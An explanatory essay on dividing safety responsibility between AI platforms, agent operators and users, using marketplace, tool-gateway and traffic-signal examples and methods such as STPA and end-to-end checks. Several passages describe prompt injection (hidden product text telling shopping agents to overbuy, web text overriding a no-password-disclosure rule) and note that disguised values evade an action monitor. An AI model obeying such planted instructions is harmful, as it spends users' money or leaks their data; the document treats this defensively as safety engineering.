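# Dividing safety responsibility between AI platforms and the agents that use them

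## What platforms, agents and operators each do

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and acts for a person or organisation with little step-by-step direction. It can search for a product, negotiate the price and pay. Agents do much of their work through platforms, which are systems that let many agents act on each other or on shared resources, such as an online marketplace, a gateway to software tools or the controller of a set of traffic signals. Platforms increasingly use their own AI to admit, match, check, price or direct agents.

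When something goes wrong while an agent is using a platform, at least two systems, the agent and the platform, might have prevented it, and they usually have different owners. Dividing safety responsibility means deciding in advance which safety properties each side must ensure. A safety property is a condition that must hold to avoid harm, for example that no order exceeds what the user authorised. Each side can easily leave too much to the other. A platform's owner may assume that well-trained agents will behave, while the company behind an agent may assume that the platform will catch the agent's mistakes.

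It is hard to measure how much agent traffic platforms now carry. Forter's *Agentic BFCM* (2026), a live count from a fraud-prevention company's network of merchants, put the orders that agents placed between 26 and 30 November 2026 at 197 times the level of the 2025 peak season, but this doesn't show what share of all orders came from agents. Cloudflare's *The Internet has a second audience* (2026) reports that more than half the traffic reaching sites on the company's network is automated, with AI agents the fastest-growing part. That automated traffic includes every kind of bot, and agents acting for somebody are a smaller part of it. Among crawlers whose purpose Cloudflare could identify, 52% of requests in June 2026 were for training AI models, as Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear report in *Content Independence Day, one year on*.

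### The four roles

The developer trains the model that an agent or platform runs on. The operator deploys an agent and decides which tools it may call, how much it may spend, and when it must stop and ask. The user instructs the agent and receives the result. The platform's owner writes its rules and decides what its software checks.

Someone who runs an agent on a home computer is both its operator and its user, but an employee whose IT department set up the agent is only its user. The developer may have no part in the deployment. *Your site, your rules*, a Cloudflare post by Lee and Becker, observes that the company that built a bot is less and less often the one running it. Its example is a site owner who might trust the payments company Stripe but not everyone who has added Stripe's tools to a weekend project. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) deals with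 this by separating the model from the agent instance, which is one running copy with its own user, tools, memory and history. Two instances of the same model can behave differently and can deserve different treatment.

### A marketplace

Suppose a user asks an agent to buy a second-hand phone in good condition for no more than $300, and a seller's agent has a phone to sell and a minimum price. Researchers have simulated markets roughly like this. In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), assistant agents represent consumers, service agents represent restaurants, and a shared interface authenticates them and routes their messages. *BazaarBench* (2026) is closer to the phone example. In its basic version, 100 agents trade used goods for 30 simulated days, each with an inventory, a maximum price for what it buys and a minimum price for what it sells.

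At first, only the user and the operator's system have the instruction. The agent then sends the platform a search, and the platform's AI selects and orders the listings, which largely determines what the agent will consider. The agent exchanges messages with another agent, one makes an offer and the other accepts, and the platform records a commitment and then a change of ownership. The operator can block the offer before the agent sends it, and the platform can later refuse to record the deal. The user can step in only if the agent pauses to ask. Once the sale has gone through, somebody has to reverse it.

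How much a platform can check depends largely on the form in which information arrives. *BazaarBench* gives agents 31 types of action, ten of which accept free text, and its platform stores that text without interpreting it. If the seller's agent describes a cracked phone as flawless, the platform may hold both a record of the phone's condition and the false message without comparing them. The buyer's agent can read the message but cannot inspect the phone. The platform also has no record of the buyer's $300 ceiling unless someone provides it.

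Ownership here is split among at least three parties. The marketplace company owns the records and the ranking AI, one operator runs the buying agent, and another runs the selling agent. Both agents may still use the same developer's model, as all 100 agents do in the basic version of *BazaarBench*.

### A tool gateway

A gateway sits between agents and the resources they use, such as a company database, a payment service or a shop's stock. This makes it a natural enforcement point, a place where someone can check a proposed action and stop it before it takes effect.

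In retail, Walmart introduced an Agent Gateway, Agent Profiles and a set of terms for AI agents in *Making It Possible for Agents to Shop on Behalf of Customers* (2026). Approved agents can search Walmart's stock and buy through the gateway, which uses the Model Context Protocol, a standard that Anthropic created for connecting AI systems to outside tools and data, according to a Ukrainian news report, *Walmart впроваджує агентську комерцію, запускаючи власний Agent Gateway* (Сизов, 2026). Customers authorise each agent under its own profile in their account. They can require their approval for every purchase or let the agent buy alone up to a spending limit, according to The Straits Times' *Walmart launches tools for AI agents to shop for customers* (2026). PYMNTS' *Walmart Turns to Meta’s Muse to Power Black Friday* (2026) reports that by late November customers could use Muse, Meta's consumer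 agent, to shop at Walmart through the gateway.

Suppose a customer sets a $50 limit and tells Muse to reorder some coffee. Meta has the conversation, while Walmart has the account, the limit and the purchase history. Сизов reports that the gateway is meant to let people rebuy their usual brands without giving the agent that history. When Muse sends a request, a gateway of this kind can check that Muse is an approved agent, that the customer authorised it and that the total is under $50, and then place or refuse the order.

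The customer chooses the spending limit, and the platform enforces it. An agent that misread the limit, or followed instructions hidden in a product description, still could not spend $60 by this route, but it could spend $45 on the wrong coffee. Only the customer and Meta's system have the original request, so they are responsible for catching that mistake.

Gateways also have trouble identifying who is behind a request. Cloudflare's *Agents aren't humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) describes servers that receive requests through intermediaries and can't identify the users behind them. Lee and Becker suggest a partial fix in which each request carries the operator's name in an existing web header. A site's decision to admit that operator then still applies when the request has passed through several intermediaries.

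### A signal controller

The third case is a hypothetical controller whose AI directs automated vehicles through a group of junctions. A passenger gives a car a destination. The car's driving agent plans a route and reports the car's position, speed and intended turn as it nears a junction. The controller's AI combines these reports with data from roadside detectors, decides which streams of traffic move next and for how long, and sends the decision to every nearby vehicle. The car then crosses or waits, depending on that decision.

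The controller has data on every approach, so it can keep a queue from backing up into the next junction. No single car could check this from its own sensors, so it is an aggregate property, meaning a safety property of many agents taken together. But a car's camera may detect a pedestrian whom the roadside detectors miss, such as one stepping out from behind a van. The controller can withhold a green light but cannot apply the car's brakes, so the car should brake for the pedestrian even on green. The passenger can do very little in the second or two available, and nobody can reverse a collision afterwards.

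A city might own a junction's controller and buy its AI from a supplier, while a fleet company operates the car and a different company trained the driving model. Four organisations are then involved at one junction, and other cars may involve more.

### One company in several roles, and platforms that err

A single company can hold several roles. Meta both makes and runs Muse. OpenAI makes ChatGPT, operates it as a shopping agent, and has its own Agentic Commerce Protocol, which ChatGPT uses to check out at stores. Cloudflare filters agents for site owners, and its Developer Platform runs automations for thousands of operators. Some of these automations presumably visit the same sites. A company in this position can quickly fix a fault on both the agent and platform sides, but it is also checking its own work, so its two checks may not count as independent safeguards.

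Not every platform rule is a safety rule. The Straits Times reported that Amazon blocks third-party shopping agents, while Walmart allows them. Lee and Becker announced that from 15 September 2026, sites new to Cloudflare would by default block agents on pages with ads, because site owners want human attention there. That may be a fair commercial choice, but it does not make agents safer on other pages.

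The platform's own AI can also make mistakes. Forter, which sells fraud screening, warns stores that agents clicking through ordinary web pages look like the bots that filters are meant to block, so a blanket filter turns away paying customers. Forter has a commercial interest in saying so, but the problem is real, and a looser filter lets in more fraud. Mistakes in ranking or pricing could do more damage because they affect so many agents at once. If a ranking model puts a fraudulent listing first, every agent running that search gets it first. Traffic engineers have long planned for faulty controllers. Conventional American signal cabinets contain a separate conflict monitor that switches the junction to flashing lights if it detects green signals for two conflicting movements. An AI controller would need a similar safeguard at least as much.

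### Enforcement, accountability and liability

People often confuse enforcement, accountability and liability for safety rules. Only a party that can stop an action before it takes effect can enforce a rule. Accountability is the duty of a named party to explain a failure and put it right. Liability is the legal duty to pay for harm, and it depends on contracts and statutes that vary by jurisdiction.

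In the coffee example, a software fault at the gateway might let through an order for $340. The gateway is the enforcement point, so its owner must explain why the check failed, but the agent's operator must also explain why the agent tried to spend $340 on coffee. The customer's refund might come from the store, the agent's operator or a card company that had no part in the fault. Who enforces a check, who explains a failure and who refunds the customer are separate questions, and answering one doesn't answer the others. In the junction example, the car has to brake for the pedestrian because nothing else can, but the city may have to answer for signal timing that put them in the same place.

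A platform is not necessarily liable for a harm just because it could have stopped it, and regulators have been unreceptive to the argument that nobody is liable when an agent acts by itself. *The Future of Agentic AI* (2026), a foresight paper by the DRCF (a forum of four British regulators), says that an agent's autonomy does not diminish an organisation's responsibility for complying with the law. The paper is not a statement of policy, but on this point it only applies existing rules. It adds that responsibility is harder to establish where many agents interact and errors cascade.

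Tying an agent's actions to a legal person, much as a number plate ties a car to a driver, helps divide responsibility. Chan and colleagues argue that this is useful even when the person named is not wholly to blame. For example, an employee who used the agent, a manager who reviewed its actions and the company that employed them both could each bear part of the responsibility.

### Agent infrastructure and defence in depth

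That link between agent and person is part of what Chan and colleagues call agent infrastructure, which consists of technical systems and shared protocols, external to agents, that mediate and influence how agents interact with their surroundings. They contrast it with changes to the AI system itself, such as training or prompting. They compare those changes to driver training, and agent infrastructure to road safety measures such as traffic lights, roundabouts and speed cameras.

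They give agent infrastructure three functions. The first is attribution, which includes tying actions to legal identities, certifying facts about an agent (such as which tools it can use or how much autonomy it has) and giving each instance an identifier. The second is shaping interactions. A platform can give agents a separate channel, which it could close if a malicious prompt started spreading between them, without interrupting service to human customers. An oversight layer can flag a proposed action and let someone reject it, as Walmart's purchase approvals do. Escrow can hold the payment for the phone until the buyer has it. The third is detecting and remedying harm through incident reports and rollbacks. Rollbacks undo what an agent did, and they suit the marketplace and the gateway far better than the junction.

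Chan and colleagues catalogue research directions but do not test whether the parts work. They acknowledge that an identifier is of little use unless other parties recognise it. They also note that oversight layers and rollbacks are useful even if few adopt them, but that people start to ignore an oversight layer's flags when they get too many.

They also describe infrastructure and changes to the agent as often complementary. This is close to defence in depth, an older idea in safety engineering, which means using several safeguards so that harm occurs only if all of them fail. Suppose someone hides text in a product description telling shopping agents to buy ten of the item. The developer has trained the model to ignore such text. If that fails, the operator's software may hold back an unusually large order, and if that fails too, the customer's spending limit at the gateway may stop it.

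A safeguard counts as a layer only against harms it can catch. A spending limit, for example, won't stop a purchase that is cheap but wrong. The layers must also not all fail for the same reason, a problem engineers call common-cause failure. If the agent and the gateway's checking AI run on the same model, one hidden instruction may fool both. The protection a second layer adds should therefore be measured.

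A layer can control only the actions that pass through it. Forter found that in the week of 23 November 2026, 80% of agent orders on its network went through stores' ordinary web pages, with the agent filling in the forms as a person would, and 20% went through a protocol made for agents. The web pages' share had been 15% in the week of 7 September. A spending limit set in a gateway doesn't apply to orders that bypass the gateway. Those orders still have to go through the store's normal checkout, but the store may have no sign that the customer is software.

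## Sorting safety properties by who can see and stop the harm

Before dividing responsibility, the people involved need a list of what could go wrong, and a list written from memory tends to miss harms that arise between systems. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives an example from Washington State's car ferries. A rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved with its engine off. Parked cars on a ferry move with their engines off, so the device disabled them, and the ferry system stopped until enough tow trucks arrived. Both the device and the ferry had worked as designed.

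STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) is a method for finding such harms in advance. Leveson and Thomas, writing about their own method, report that in comparisons it found every accident scenario that older methods found, and many more.

### From losses to constraints

Suppose clinics use agents to order gloves on a marketplace. The marketplace accepts orders on a supplier's behalf and sends the supplier a list of them each evening.

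An STPA analyst starts with losses, which are outcomes that the people involved are unwilling to accept. Here a clinic could run out of gloves, pay for the wrong ones, or give latex gloves to a nurse with an allergy.

The next step is to identify hazards, which are states of the whole system that will lead to a loss if conditions are bad enough. One example is that the marketplace has accepted more orders than the supplier can deliver. An agent misreading a stock figure is only a possible cause of that hazard, and an analyst who starts from causes is likely to overlook others. Leveson and Thomas suggest grouping hazards if there are more than about seven to ten.

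A hazard can be restated as a constraint that rules it out. Here, the marketplace must not accept more orders than the supplier can deliver. A second constraint requires the marketplace, if it has accepted too many orders, to detect this and warn the clinics while they can still buy elsewhere. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) derives constraints in the same way from eight hazards of advanced AI.

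The analyst then draws a diagram of who controls what, with commands pointing down and feedback pointing up. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) notes that the controllers can be people, teams, computer programs or AI agents. In the glove market, a clinic's manager instructs the agent, the operator sets its permissions, the agent places orders, and the marketplace accepts or refuses them. A command shown in the diagram may still arrive late or have no effect. The diagram can already expose faults, such as a controller that lacks the feedback it needs. Here, the agent learns whether the marketplace accepted its order, but not how much the supplier has promised to everyone else.

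The next step is to find unsafe control actions. A controller can fail to give a needed command, give one that it shouldn't, give one at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or stop one too soon or continue it too long. The marketplace might accept an order after the day's capacity has run out. An agent might reorder gloves only after the clinic has run out, or order twice because the first confirmation was slow. Each entry has to include its context, because a normal action like accepting an order is unsafe only in certain conditions.

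Leveson and Thomas say analysts must keep an unsafe action on the list even when a safeguard exists elsewhere, because that safeguard may fail. This rule is especially useful when two companies are involved and each is tempted to point to the other's safeguard.

Finally, the analyst works backwards from each unsafe action to its causes. The marketplace might accept too many orders because the supplier's capacity figure is a day old, which suggests a further requirement limiting how old the figure can be.

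Each unsafe action belongs to a controller, so forbidding that action gives a constraint on that controller. For example, the marketplace must not accept orders beyond the supplier's capacity, and the agent must not reorder while an earlier order is unresolved. But several controllers can often prevent the same hazard, and STPA leaves the choice between them to the designers.

Split ownership makes this harder. Leveson and Thomas advise drawing the system's boundary around the parts its designers can control, and assuming the worst of everything outside. The marketplace's engineers can't redesign the clinics' agents, so they have to plan for agents that behave badly. The agents' operators have to treat the marketplace the same way. If each company analyses only its own side, both can miss a hazard like the disabled rental cars, so the companies need at least one diagram that covers both sides.

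### Four tests for placing a property

A layer is a good place for a safety property if it gets the information it needs in time, can act before the harm takes effect, is hard to bypass, and has an owner with a reason to act.

*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) separates layers by when the relevant information first becomes available. In its example, a caregiver tells a robot to visit rooms 12, 15 and 18 and to bring water if needed. Before the robot moves, software can check its plan against the instruction and the house rules. The software needs current information about the building to establish that room 15 is closed for a clinical procedure, and it can detect a resident stepping into the corridor only while the robot is moving. The first check can't use facts that don't exist yet, however careful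 it is. Bensalem and colleagues argue that three layers are the minimum. That number depends on the three kinds of safety they chose, but the point about timing applies to any number of layers.

A layer that receives a record of a payment only in the next day's log can report a problem but can't prevent it. *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls* (Koch, 2026) offers a rubric for deciding which rules to enforce while an agent is running. Rules are good candidates if software can apply them without much judgement, the facts they need are available before the action, and the harm they prevent is hard to undo. In Koch's example of an agent that buys supplies for a company, a list of approved vendors and a requirement for human approval of purchases above €5,000 both easily meet these criteria.

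A requirement that the agent rank suppliers fairly does not pass the rubric, and Koch assigns it to the design of the ranking, periodic audits and human review. A company could instead program its gateway to cap each supplier at 30% of orders, but that rule might run perfectly and still have little to do with fairness. Koch calls a badly placed rule a design failure "even if it executes correctly". The rubric is supported by only this one worked case, but it is a useful reminder that some properties need an owner and an audit rather than a rule enforced at the gateway.

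Orders placed through ordinary web pages bypass a gateway's checks. An attacker can also bypass a check inside the agent. For example, text hidden in a web page can override an operator's instruction that the model never reveal passwords.

The owner of a layer that can see and stop a harm may have no incentive to do so. Leveson and Thomas include regulation, insurance, the courts and self-interest among the means of controlling a system, alongside its hardware and software.

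Some of these tests matter more than others. A layer that lacks the information, acts too late or is easy to bypass can't guarantee a property, however willing its owner is. A missing incentive is easier to fix, because a contract or a law can supply one. If only one layer passes the other tests, giving its owner a reason to act is better than moving the check to a layer where it can't work.

Where several layers could help, one should be primary, meaning that layer's owner guarantees the property. *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (2026) formalizes this distinction. Checks at the agent's own level catch some suspicious requests early, on a best-effort basis. A separate mediation layer examines the details of each action and enforces the rules however the agent arrived at it. The paper's safety proof relies only on the mediation layer, so the guarantee holds even if every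 check at the agent's level fails.

### The end-to-end argument

Network designers have had to make a similar decision for decades about what a network should do and what to leave to the programs that use it. In *End-to-End Arguments in System Design*, Saltzer, Reed and Clark (1984) argued that some functions can't be implemented completely and correctly without the knowledge and help of the application at the endpoints. A network can provide a partial version of these functions to improve performance, but it can't provide a complete one by itself.

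"End-to-End Arguments in System Design" uses moving a file from computer A to computer B as its main example. A's disk may return the wrong data. Software or memory on either machine may corrupt the file during copying, the network may lose or alter part of it, and either machine may crash. A perfect network would remove only one of these threats.

Saltzer and colleagues therefore put the decisive check at the ends. A stores a checksum, a short value calculated from the file's contents. After B writes the file to its disk, it reads the file back, recalculates the checksum and sends the result to A. If the two values match, the transfer is complete. Otherwise, the program can retry it. This check catches errors wherever they arose, and the program needs it no matter how reliable the network is.

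A more reliable network is still useful. If the network loses one message in 100, a file of 100 messages arrives intact about 37% of the time, and a file of 1,000 messages about once in 23,000 attempts. Retries inside the network save a lot of time, while the final check ensures that the file is correct.

In the glove market, the equivalent final check is to compare the order with the manager's request. The marketplace can reduce mistakes by describing products accurately, but only the clinic's side has the request needed for this check.

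Saltzer and colleagues also point out that a network can remove copies it created itself, but it treats a request that a program sends twice as two different messages. Likewise, an agent that gives up waiting and orders again sends the marketplace two valid orders, and the marketplace cannot tell whether the clinic wants both. The operator's software can solve this by giving the retry the same reference number as the original order, so that the marketplace can discard the duplicate.

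The end-to-end argument is a guideline, "not an absolute rule", and Saltzer and colleagues warn that identifying the ends takes care. The ends of a glove order are arguably the manager and the supplier, with both the agent and the marketplace in between. Clark and Blumenthal, in *The end-to-end argument and application design*, note that the 1984 paper divides a system simply into the communications network and "the rest". That division doesn't directly address servers that stand between users, such as a marketplace. The argument therefore supports putting a check wherever someone has the knowledge to complete it, which for some properties is the marketplace rather than the agent.

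### When the ends are hostile

In the file transfer, both computers cooperate to deliver the file. In 2001, Blumenthal and Clark pointed out in *Rethinking the design of the Internet* that the original examples all assume this cooperation, while the internet had filled with spammers, attackers and others unwilling to cooperate. Making such a network trustworthy seems to require more enforcement in the middle. Their example is multiplayer games in which some players modify their software to cheat. The designers can build cheat detection into every player's copy, or they can route play through a central server and check it there. If the detector is in the player's copy, a cheat who can modify the game may also be able to remove it.

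Blumenthal and Clark keep the end-to-end argument. It has always covered only requirements that the ends can meet correctly, so it doesn't apply to something that only the middle can do. Some checks at the ends still work against hostile senders. A recipient who deletes spam on arrival gets rid of it as completely as if the network had stopped it, but by then it has used the recipient's time and network capacity, which affects who has an incentive to filter.

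They also say that a control point inside a network needs the traffic to pass through it and must be able to inspect enough of that traffic to make a decision. Encryption can prevent this inspection, and then the control point can do little except block the communication altogether. A marketplace has the same problem with anything the clinic and its agent don't share with it.

Tran, Dhesi and colleagues (2026) apply this reasoning to AI agents in *Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem*. An agent is an endpoint that an attacker can turn against its user through hidden instructions. Such an agent can't reliably block its own leaks, because it would have to enforce the restrictions on itself. Tran and colleagues propose running separate software beside each agent, where the agent can't tamper with it. This software would allow, edit or refuse each outgoing message, or hold it for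 the user's approval.

In their design, that software belongs to the company running the agents, so a check can move out of the agent without moving to the platform. Checks for leaks should stay on the operator's side, because a clinic's patient list has already leaked by the time a marketplace receives it.

The limitations that Tran and colleagues list show that this kind of control leaves part of the job for others to complete, although they say it leaves none. Whether a message is appropriate often depends on the task, and the agent supplies part of that context, so an attacker who controls the agent may be able to mislead the checker too. Sending the user's instruction straight to the checker would reduce this risk. The checker also can't see what an outside service does with data after receiving it. The paper proposes a design and reports no tests.

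Some violations may be tolerable. Blumenthal and Clark imagine web browsers that track taxable purchases. Some people would use modified browsers to avoid the tax, and a government might accept the lost revenue. A marketplace could similarly trust agents to report their packaging preferences, but a city can't let each car decide whether its light is green.

### Contracts between layers

Once the safety properties are assigned, the platform and the agent each need to know what they can count on from the other. Engineers write this down in assume-guarantee contracts, in which each component guarantees something if certain assumptions hold.

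Bensalem and colleagues link three such contracts for their robot. The planning layer guarantees a plan that follows the instruction and the rules. The next layer assumes such a plan and guarantees that the robot operates only in approved conditions. The layer that controls movement assumes those conditions and guarantees that the robot won't collide with anything. In the classical form, a guarantee no longer holds once its assumption fails. Bensalem and colleagues would prefer guarantees that weaken gradually, but nobody yet has a good measure of how far a plan written in ordinary language is from an acceptable one.

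Each layer's guarantee is probabilistic. If each layer keeps its guarantee with probability 0.99, all three do so with probability at least 0.99 + 0.99 + 0.99 − 2 = 0.97. This holds even if the failures are related, because the chance of any failure is highest when failures never coincide, and the three 1% chances then add up to 3%. Each layer covers a different danger, so the layers don't back each other up, and adding another gives the system one more guarantee that has to hold.

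Engineers have to estimate the probabilities again whenever the model changes. The framework also covers only a single agent, and Bensalem and colleagues say the most important remaining work is extending it to messages between agents.

In the glove market, the marketplace and the operator have contracts with each other. The marketplace guarantees that it won't oversell, assuming the supplier's capacity figure is current. The operator guarantees that each order matches an instruction, assuming the marketplace describes its products correctly. A safety property can fail when one side assumes more than the other guarantees.

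Saltzer and colleagues describe a case of this at M.I.T., where gateways connected several local networks. The system checked each packet as it travelled between gateways. Programmers knew about this check and assumed that the network would deliver their files intact, but nothing protected the data while a gateway was storing it. One gateway developed a fault that swapped two bytes about once in every million. Over time it corrupted many of an operating system's source files, and their owners had to compare them by hand with old printed listings.

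The same mistake is easy to make with agents. *Securing Agentic AI* (Lotfi, Shanto and colleagues, 2026) examines Agent2Agent, a widely adopted protocol through which agents delegate work to each other. The protocol gives only optional guidance on identity and trust, and leaves both to whoever implements it. Agents also describe their own abilities, and the protocol has no way to verify the descriptions. If a marketplace using it assumed that buyers' operators investigate sellers' agents, while those operators assumed that the marketplace admits only genuine ones, a fraudulent seller would get past both.

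Leveson and Thomas warn that controllers working in parallel can suffer from diffusion of responsibility, and recommend reviewing their responsibilities for conflicts and gaps. For a platform and an operator, this means comparing their contracts and matching every assumption to a guarantee at least as strong. They can record each control in Koch's format, which lists who is acting, the type of action, what it affects, the conditions, the decision, the evidence to keep and the accountable owner. If neither company agrees to be named as the accountable owner, they have found a gap in responsibility.

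### Orders that are safe one at a time

Now suppose the supplier can deliver $200,000 of gloves a day, and one morning 600 agents each order $500 worth. Every order is within its user's limit, so every operator's checks pass. But the orders total $300,000, so the supplier can fill only 400 of them, and the other 200 clinics will go without.

Staying within the supplier's capacity is an aggregate property. Leveson and Thomas illustrate the same kind of problem with air traffic. If airlines each chose their own times and routes, they might all try to land in Chicago at 5 pm, so air traffic control manages the airspace as a whole.

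Only the marketplace sees all 600 orders before accepting them. It can refuse any over the limit, and no agent can order there without its acceptance. The supplier won't notice the problem until the list arrives in the evening, when the clinics have already lost a day. The marketplace is therefore the right place for the check, though it may have an incentive to accept too many orders. If it charges a 5% fee on acceptance, it earns $15,000 by taking every order and $10,000 by stopping at the limit. Charging the fee on delivery would remove that incentive.

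To keep orders within the remaining capacity, the marketplace has to accept each order and deduct it from that capacity in a single step. Giving the agents more information would not be enough. If the marketplace published the remaining capacity, all 600 agents could read "$200,000" at nine o'clock, conclude that there was plenty of room for a $500 order, and buy, for a total of $300,000.

Fixed shares also work badly. Dividing $200,000 among 600 agents gives each about $333, which is too little for even one order. The shares would block every agent even on a quiet day with only 300 agents, although their $150,000 of orders would fit within the $200,000.

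The marketplace's view is also limited, because it can't see what the supplier has promised to customers elsewhere. If the supplier has promised them $80,000 of that day's gloves, the marketplace can follow its rule and still oversell by $80,000. Its contract with the supplier should therefore reserve a specific amount for orders from this marketplace.

Harm can also build up over a series of actions by a single agent. Lotfi and colleagues call for trajectory assurance, which means checking that a whole sequence of actions stays within the rules. In one of their examples, an agent managing a 5G network repeatedly lowers the priority of the part reserved for public safety. Each change passes its own check, but eventually the network misses a required recovery deadline. In another, a hospital agent speeds up several discharges that are each justified but together break a rule about how long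 patients should stay under observation. Both examples are hypothetical cases from a research agenda, and neither involves an attacker. Lotfi and colleagues argue that current safeguards would struggle with them. Many safeguards consider each action separately, and those that track sequences follow one agent at a time, so they miss violations that arise between agents.

Whoever can track a running total should enforce limits on it, and that isn't always the platform. If a clinic has a weekly budget of $2,000 and its agent buys from three marketplaces, each marketplace sees only part of the spending, so the clinic's operator has to enforce the limit.

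The reverse of the 600 orders is a single order that looks fine to the platform but is wrong for the user, like the wrong coffee bought within the agent's limit. Suppose a manager asks for nitrile gloves because a nurse is allergic to latex, and the agent orders $500 of latex gloves. The operator's software can compare the order with the instruction before sending it, or ask the manager to approve it. The marketplace can help by stating the material clearly and accepting returns.

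The clinic could also register a "no latex" rule with the marketplace, which would then have the information it needs to refuse the order itself. But this gives the marketplace a little more information about the clinic's staff, and it works only for rules that the clinic can state precisely in advance.

### Allocating properties in the three cases

The table below applies the tests to the marketplace, the tool gateway and the signal controller. The primary layer must guarantee the property, and the backup makes failures rarer or limits the damage. "Operator" means the agent and the software its operator runs around it.

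Some rows are debatable. A seller knows a used phone's condition best but may profit from hiding it, so the platform is a better choice for ensuring honest listings. A car can avoid making a traffic queue worse by staying out of a junction until its exit is clear, but it can't see the queue forming several streets away.

| Case | Property | Primary | Backup | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marketplace | Accepted orders stay within the supplier's capacity | Platform | Supplier, by warning buyers of a shortfall | Only the platform sees every order before accepting it |
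| Marketplace | The item matches what the user asked for | Operator | User, through approvals and returns | The platform doesn't have the full instruction |
| Marketplace | One instruction leads to one purchase | Operator | Platform, by querying identical orders | Only the operator can tell a retry from a second order |
| Marketplace | Listings describe goods honestly | Platform | Operator, by checking for inconsistencies | The seller may gain from lying, and the buyer's agent can't inspect the goods |
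| Gateway | No purchase exceeds the customer's limit | Platform | Operator, with its own limit | A hijacked agent can't avoid the check on this route |
| Gateway | Only agents that the customer authorised can buy | Platform | Operator, by protecting its credentials | The platform holds the authorisation and can refuse the request |
| Gateway | Private conversations don't reach the shop | Operator, outside the model | Platform, by requesting only necessary data | The data has already leaked when it reaches the platform |
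| Signals | Conflicting streams never get a green light together | Platform, with a separate conflict monitor | Car, by braking | The controller sets all the lights |
| Signals | Queues don't block the next junction | Platform | Car, by waiting until its exit is clear | No single car can see the whole queue |
| Signals | The car doesn't hit a pedestrian | Operator, through the car's driving agent | Platform, by delaying the green light | Only the car can brake in the second or two available |

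## Enforcing rules at the platform

The platform is the primary layer for six of the ten properties in the table above. To guarantee a property, it needs an enforcement point that every relevant action must pass through before taking effect, which security engineers call complete mediation. If 5% of orders can reach the supplier without a check, the marketplace can't guarantee that orders stay within the supplier's capacity, even if it checks the other 95% perfectly.

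### From a proposed action to a logged decision

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAgentFlow*, describe a system that puts one shared check in front of many agents. They designed it for agents working in a single user's or company's environment, but a marketplace could follow much the same steps. When a clinic's agent orders gloves, the marketplace would do the following:

1. Admit the agent. The marketplace confirms which agent is calling, which clinic it acts for and what that clinic allows it to do. OpenAgentFlow starts later, once an agent has produced an action, so a marketplace would have to add this step.
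2. Put the proposed action into a standard form. OpenAgentFlow turns every click, text entry and tool call into a record with nine fields: the session, the agent, the channel, the type of action, its target, its content, where the content came from, other context and the time. One rule can then cover an order whether the agent filled in a form or called the marketplace's software directly.
3. Check the record against the rules and against what has already happened.
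4. Commit the action or refuse it. OpenAgentFlow can also rewrite an action to remove the offending part, or escalate it for further review.
5. Log the action, the rule that applied, the decision and the evidence, which investigators may need if harm follows.

OpenAgentFlow divides the third step into four stages. The first applies explicit rules, such as a ban on a scheduling agent looking up contacts. The second compares the action's content with sensitive values that the system has seen earlier in the session. A small language model then assesses the cases these two stages leave undecided, and a larger one decides any cases that are still unresolved or that a rule has marked for review. The first two stages each took less than half a millisecond in 99% of the cases they decided.

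The second stage requires a record of earlier actions. In one of the paper's examples, an accounting agent reads payroll data, a finance agent puts some of it into a budget report, and a sales agent sends the report to a customer. Each step looks ordinary, and the sales agent may have no information about where the figures came from. OpenAgentFlow records sensitive values when they first appear and checks later actions for them. It traces where a value came from using what its own checkpoints observed rather than an agent's account.

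This memory covers one session. The 600 clinics ordering gloves would be in 600 separate sessions, so the marketplace would still need its own running total of all their orders.

A platform can't retrain or reprogram other people's agents, so it helps to keep the rules outside them. Chen and colleagues added six new rules to a running system, which enforced all six without any change to the agents. In 24 further cases that tested the limits of such rules, the system made three mistakes, such as treating a short number as part of a stored phone number.

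### How well the check works

Chen and colleagues wrote 300 test cases, 172 of which a correct system should block. OpenAgentFlow blocked 164 of these. It missed eight of the ten cases with a disguised sensitive value, and it wrongly blocked all ten harmless values that looked sensitive, such as order numbers. An attacker who knows how the matching works would use disguised values every time, so the 95% success rate is a poor measure of how well the system would stop such an attacker.

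The same cases show how much the history of a session matters. AgentSpec, another system for checking agents' actions against rules, blocked none of the 172 cases when it saw only the current action. With the same rules and a record of earlier actions, it blocked 94%. Most of the cases involve data moving from one app to another, which partly explains the size of the gap. The comparison also includes an agent with safety instructions in its prompt but no later check. This agent necessarily scores zero because the test starts from actions that an agent has already proposed, so its score doesn't measure whether the instructions work.

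On a public benchmark of 1,220 cases, OpenAgentFlow stopped 340 of 352 unsafe actions and 17 of 868 safe ones. When the researchers gave every case directly to the larger language model, it stopped 347 unsafe actions and about 99 safe ones. The staged check therefore missed seven more unsafe actions but raised about 82 fewer false alarms. That is probably a good trade for orders a clinic can cancel, but a poor one for irreversible payments.

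Each case in that benchmark included the user's request, but a marketplace often has only the order. Chen and colleagues exclude unstated user intentions from their system's scope. One of the main objections to relying on a strong platform is that it can enforce a rule perfectly and still approve the wrong purchase.

The platform could require agents to share their full instructions, but it could then use that information against users. For example, a marketplace that knows a buyer will pay up to $300 for a phone has a reason to show phones at $299. It is better for users to register only the limits they want the platform to enforce, and for the operator to check the rest.

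### Actions that go around the check

Chen and colleagues say their guarantee covers only actions that pass through the controllers and tool connections they have fitted with the check (the "instrumented boundary"). The system does not check actions that take another route. In a trial on an emulated Android phone, where agents used real apps, the system blocked 82.5% of attacks, and two of the 100 runs left no usable record.

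A company can build checks into the tools its own agents use. A marketplace does not control the tools on a clinic's computer, and most of the agent orders that Forter counted in late November came through ordinary web pages. Two agents could also meet on a marketplace and arrange payment elsewhere.

The best place for a check is the last step that all routes share. In the glove market, that is when the software records an accepted order. A capacity limit works well there because it applies equally to people and agents.

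### Blocking an act or punishing it

A marketplace that refuses orders beyond a supplier's capacity doesn't need to punish anyone for placing them. But the agents of two glove sellers might gradually stop competing, with one selling only latex gloves and the other only nitrile. No single offer breaks a rule, so the marketplace can only detect the pattern afterwards and impose a penalty.

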